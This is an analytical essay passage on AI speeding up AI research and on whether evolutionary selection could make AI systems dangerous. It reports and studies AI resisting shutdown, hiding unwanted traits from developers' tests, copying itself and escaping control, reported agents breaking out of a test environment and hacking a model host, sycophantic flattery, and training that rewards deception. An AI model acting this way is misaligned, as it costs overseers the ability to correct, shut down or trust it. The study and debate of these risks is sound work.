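The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

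This estimate is uncertain. It relies on an index that combines many benchmarks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than the data suggested, or that its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

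METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. They ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as a cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Hanson expected leaks of this kind to keep competitors close together.

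If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If each used to provide half of the progress, and training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

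Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' work. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

rate of improvement in methods = constant × √(work × computing for experiments)

so doubling the rate with the same computing requires four times as much work, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, though she says that the true figure could easily be much higher or lower.

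She notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put the figure at about twelve, but those reports don't confirm much. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and said that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because few people had answered it and because people find it hard to estimate such speedups accurately. Cotra's figure also assumes that extra work can make up for scarce computing. If it mostly can't, even a tenfold increase in work would not have doubled progress, so either METR's estimate is too high or the acceleration has some other cause.

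METR's assessment is the best evidence so far that AI is a crane helping to build better cranes, and that progress has sped up as a result. But it doesn't show that progress will keep speeding up. The speedup could be a single step, like those in Hanson's history of the economy, in which growth settled at a new rate after each jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support this reading, with one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, but he thinks the results for unreleased models rule it out.

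The research group Epoch AI tested for continuing acceleration by fitting different curves to four measures of AI capability. The curves included a straight line and a hyperbola, which is the curve for k = 2 in the table. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method like that is a crane, but it could have sped up progress even if people had invented it without AI's help.

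AI research also still depends on people. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen signs that this could soon change. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably can't fully automate AI research, although it is much better than its predecessor at tasks whose results are easy to check. So Yudkowsky's closed loop doesn't exist yet, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

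Cotra thinks that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. By her own reasoning, AI has to contribute more each year just to keep progress at twice its former speed, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the human workforce grows only at about its old rate. If AI's contribution grows faster than that, each generation of models will take less time to build than the last, but if it grows more slowly, progress will slow down again even though the AI is still improving.

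## Whether a shared origin in selection makes AI dangerous

Rapid progress in AI is frightening only if there is reason to expect capable machines to do harm. Dennett and the people who warn about AI agree that a machine could think without a skyhook, because mindless processes have already produced brains that think. They draw different lessons from this. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that training will give AI goals nobody intended. Others fear that natural selection will act on AI as it does on animals and make it selfish. Dennett also became alarmed, but mostly about what people would do with AI and what they would mistake it for.

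### Tools, not colleagues

In his 2015 essay comparing the Singularity to an urban legend, Dennett complained that alarm about it distracted people from a nearer danger. People were handing control to machines that couldn't think, and each step made sense on its own. People with a calculator to hand rarely do long sums on paper. If a program diagnoses illnesses more reliably than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. Dennett warned that civilisation could end up on autopilot without anyone deciding that it should.

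Dennett didn't mind machines taking over tedious mental work, as long as people kept practicing their own skills and didn't credit the machines with understanding they lacked. He thought the second condition would be very hard to meet, because people had overestimated computers ever since Joseph Weizenbaum's Eliza, a simple program that imitated a therapist.

Dennett repeated the warning in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* and called for making it a crime to build an AI that impersonates a human. His 2019 essay *What Can We Do?* argued that we need intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues. People can trust one another's promises partly because everyone has something to lose, but punishment is little threat to a program that its owner can restore from a backup. In 1995 he had used the robot that guards a sleeper to show that a machine could have purposes of its own. He still thought such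 machines were possible but saw no good reason to build them.

Dennett's tone changed after ChatGPT appeared. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay for The Atlantic, Dennett (2023) accused companies that generate fake people of vandalism and said they should be liable for it. He called these fakes "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Dennett on AI*). He thought whoever controlled them could capture people's attention and play on their fears until democratic consent meant nothing. He wanted laws against both making fake people and passing them on, modeled on those against counterfeit money. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, notes that Dennett was scathing about the AI community even though many of its members were his fans.

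In interviews that year, Dennett also warned that AI might spread by being copied. Software can be copied very accurately and changes quickly, so it can evolve. He cited Darwin's point that domestication depends on controlling reproduction, and he worried about software that would live among people as rats do, without anyone breeding it.

Dennett became much more alarmed, and he began to blame particular companies for a danger he had earlier described as a gradual drift. His main fear was still that people would mistake a machine for something it wasn't. His description of the machines as clueless is harder to defend now that AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for over a century. As machines become more competent, there is less danger of giving them authority beyond their competence. But his other worries become more serious as machines improve, because people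 have less reason to practise their own skills and the machines become more convincing counterfeits of people.

### Natural selection among AI systems

The possibility that AI could evolve is central to Dan Hendrycks's argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, starts from the three conditions for natural selection that Richard Lewontin stated in 1970: variation, inheritance and differences in success.

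Hendrycks thinks AI systems will easily meet all three conditions. He expects companies, armies and individuals to adapt them to different jobs, developers to base new systems on old ones or at least reuse the data and methods that worked, and people to copy some systems more than others. He draws on Dennett only a little, citing *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* for the point that Darwinian reasoning applies outside biology.

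He also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait. If copies inherit the trait exactly, the equation reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies each individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Nothing in the equation refers to genes.

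Suppose that 10% of AI systems are hard to switch off, and that in each round these leave 1.1 times as many copies per system as the others. Under the equation, their share rises from 10% to about 10.9% in the first round. After 24 rounds, most systems are hard to switch off, even if nobody wanted this. Animals might take centuries to go through 24 generations, but software could do it very quickly.

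Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" AI, meaning AI that spreads its own information at the expense of others. The AI needn't intend to do this. Male lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals leave more descendants than those that spare them, because the mothers then mate again sooner. Similarly, an AI that has become part of a company's daily operations will outlast one that is easy to remove. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told to obey it, so it will tend to earn more for its owner. And an AI that only seems useful may spread as widely as one that is useful.

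Animals do evolve to help one another, but Hendrycks thinks the usual reasons won't protect people. Returning favours pays only while the other side has something to offer, and people may have little to offer a much more capable AI. Helping relatives spreads only if

rb > c

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, and r measures how closely related they are. For full siblings r is one half, whereas for a person and an AI it is practically zero. Hendrycks points out that we are much more closely related to cows, and that we wouldn't want AI to treat us as we treat them.

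Hendrycks expects many AI systems to push people aside gradually, as an invasive species does. This differs from the danger Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, in which one brilliant machine pursues a strange goal at any cost. Hendrycks doesn't expect that, because a machine built only to make paperclips would do badly against rivals without such a narrow goal.

His broad definition of selfishness makes part of the argument too easy. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* counts an AI that puts people out of work as selfish, even if it has no concept of a person. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also includes AI that helps people build systems that are more intelligent and harder to understand. This standard would make the power loom selfish as well. Markets clearly favour machines that replace workers, but that is little evidence that they will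 favour machines that lie to their owners or resist being switched off.

### Why bred animals are mostly tame

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that breeding cocker spaniels does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet most breeds are gentle and obedient, because people have long killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. The philosophers think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI will undergo it, then a narrower one, blind selection in the wild, to predict the results.

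Boudry and Friederich borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development is not very Darwinian, because rival companies take ideas from one another and engineers make large changes on purpose. But the most important factor is who controls reproduction. Breeders control it in dogs, but most house cats choose their own mates, so some biologists consider cats only partly domesticated. An animal that escapes and breeds without people's help has gone feral. When Boudry and Friederich wrote, people decided which AI systems to develop, copy and release.

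The example of the AI systems that are hard to switch off shows why this matters. Suppose developers notice the trait and withdraw 15% of the systems that have it in each round. These now leave

1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935

copies for every copy the others leave, and after 24 rounds their share has fallen from 10% to about 2%. The Price equation is as true of this case as of the earlier one. It can't tell anyone which traits will spread until they know what decides how many copies a system leaves.

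Hendrycks anticipated this reply. In an appendix, he argues that people under pressure from competitors don't choose freely, so distinguishing their choices from natural selection is of little use. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because governments regulate airlines and passengers avoid dangerous ones. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

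Boudry and Friederich are right that competition doesn't have to make products dangerous. But passengers care about plane safety because a crash could kill them. Buyers have less reason to avoid an AI that does its job well and harms somebody else, so the comparison with planes holds only if laws make the buyer or the developer pay for the harm. They also admit that a domesticated AI needn't be safe. People breed dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI to be good at killing.

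Their account of breeding agrees well with Dennett's late views. Their term for human culture's move towards deliberate design, "de-Darwinizing", comes from his 2017 book, and he discussed their paper with them in November 2023.

### How breeders could lose control

A breeder can select against a trait only if the breeder can detect it. In the example, developers have to withdraw more than about 9% of the hard-to-switch-off systems in each round to keep the trait from spreading again. An AI that understood what its developers wanted might hide the trait from them. Boudry and Friederich object that this is circular, because an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. That is a good objection to using natural selection to explain where the selfishness came from. But the trait could first arise as an accident of training, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and selection could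 then preserve whatever the developers' tests missed.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, made a more detailed case in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an ecosystem on a single computer. Parasitic programs that nobody had designed evolved there.

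Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Müller and his colleagues think real AI development is edging towards an ecosystem. One reason is that some companies publish their models' weights. Anyone can then copy and alter the models, and people may select them for getting past filters or keeping users hooked, whatever the original developer wanted. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also produced the many dog breeds, often unintentionally, and that selection by many breeders is still not blind selection. This is true, but a developer can't take back published weights, and so can't stop a bad line of models the way a dog breeder can stop a bad line by not mating the dogs.

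Müller and his colleagues also argue that farm animals are a misleading comparison. People bred cows for milk and maize for bigger cobs, which made neither harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which is what lets people control animals. Boudry points to chess programs, which have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming disobedient. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it is weak evidence about agents that can write software and use the internet, whose abilities include the ones they would need to get out of control.

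Boudry repeated his criticisms in the journal that had published the paper. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) added that breeders of AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and so can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails each test with probability p, its chance of passing 10,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^10,000, which is still 5% when p is about 0.0003. So 10,000 perfect results can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% level of confidence. With a million uses a day, that rate would mean about 300 failures a day, even if real use were no harder than the tests.

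Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is a risk but says that breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without knowing about genes. The difference is scale, since a dog with a hidden flaw is a danger to one neighbourhood, whereas a company may run millions of copies of a model that has one.

### If AI went feral

Breeding would turn into wild selection if AI systems could copy themselves without permission, the copies differed in ways that later copies inherited, and they could keep running without people's help. Boudry agrees that this would be dangerous and thinks it will probably happen eventually, by accident or because somebody wants it to.

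Trying to wipe out such systems could also make them tougher. Müller and his colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill the vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Any control method that isn't completely effective would favour AI that could evade it.

Boudry nevertheless doubts that feral AI would destroy humanity. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without causing a real catastrophe, and he expects well-behaved AI to help hunt down the feral kind. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. One of his readers points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Feral AI might likewise keep many of the traits its developers gave it, at least at first.

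The comparison with parasites is less reassuring than it seems. A parasite that killed all its hosts would die with them, but feral AI would be under the same restraint only while it needed people to run power stations and make chips. Boudry mentions that early humans were an exception to the general pattern, since they hunted several large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AI would be in a weaker position than those hunters because it would have to compete with tame AI as well as with people. His argument depends on the tame AI being at least as capable as the feral AI and staying tame.

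### What has already happened

Some of the abilities that feral AI would need already exist. According to Müller and colleagues, researchers have found that AI systems can copy themselves without explicit instructions and can get onto other machines by exploiting security flaws. Two readers of Boudry mention an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the readers says the agents had broken out of an isolated test environment.

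Müller and his colleagues acknowledge that the copying did not result from evolution. An AI that copies itself once is like a dog that jumps the fence, whereas a feral population takes many generations to form. A large model also needs expensive chips, so an escaped copy would have to find somebody else's and keep using them unnoticed. But AI has now been shown to copy itself, which was still an open question when Hendrycks wrote.

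There is better evidence that people can select AI for traits nobody wanted. Hendrycks warned in 2023 that rewarding answers people liked would produce AI that told them what they wanted to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In training the update, the company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users protested that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. Hendrycks had also predicted that people's attachment to an AI would make it harder to get rid of.

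This was breeding, since OpenAI controlled every step, but of the kind Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to. OpenAI noticed the flattery and removed the update, as Boudry and Friederich would expect a breeder to do, but the trait was easy to notice.

Boudry doesn't think language models really deceive anyone. A moth with false eyes on its wings gains from fooling birds because its genes are then more likely to survive. He says nothing comparable is at stake for a language model, which produces deceptive text because it learned from people who deceive. This is a good reason to doubt that today's models lie to survive. But developers keep the weights that score well in training, and a convincing false answer can score better than an honest one. Training can therefore favour deception even in a model that has no interest in its own future.

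The two sides are closer on policy than on the size of the risk. Müller and his colleagues argue that governments should act before there is proof, because the worst outcome is the collapse of society. Boudry replies that precaution can also kill people, as when several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots that was smaller than the risk from the disease. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. That seems sensible, because an agent can be useful without being able to copy itself, so a ban would give up very little.

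A wider ban on evolvable AI would be harder to write. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose assessing both the model and the whole system around it for the conditions for evolution.

### Partners instead of rivals

Other biologists, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, propose that people and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", so that selection would act on the combination, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. Something like this happened when one microbe came to live inside another, which led to the complex cells of animals and plants. Biologists call such events major transitions, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts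 seven or eight in nearly four billion years. Szathmáry, who developed the idea of major transitions with John Maynard Smith, fears that in the next one AI will dominate or replace people.

Rainey and Hochberg call their idea speculative. For people and AI to become one individual in this sense, they would have to reproduce together, so that each pairing of person and AI passed on its own versions of both. Today, parents don't pass on a particular AI to their children, and the same model serves millions of unrelated families.

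A merger wouldn't necessarily be good for both partners. The microbe that moved in became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. It has lost nearly all its genes, keeping only 37 in humans, and can no longer live on its own because the cell gradually took over most of its functions. Dennett's warning about neglected skills suggests that people could become similarly dependent on AI, even if the AI weren't selfish.
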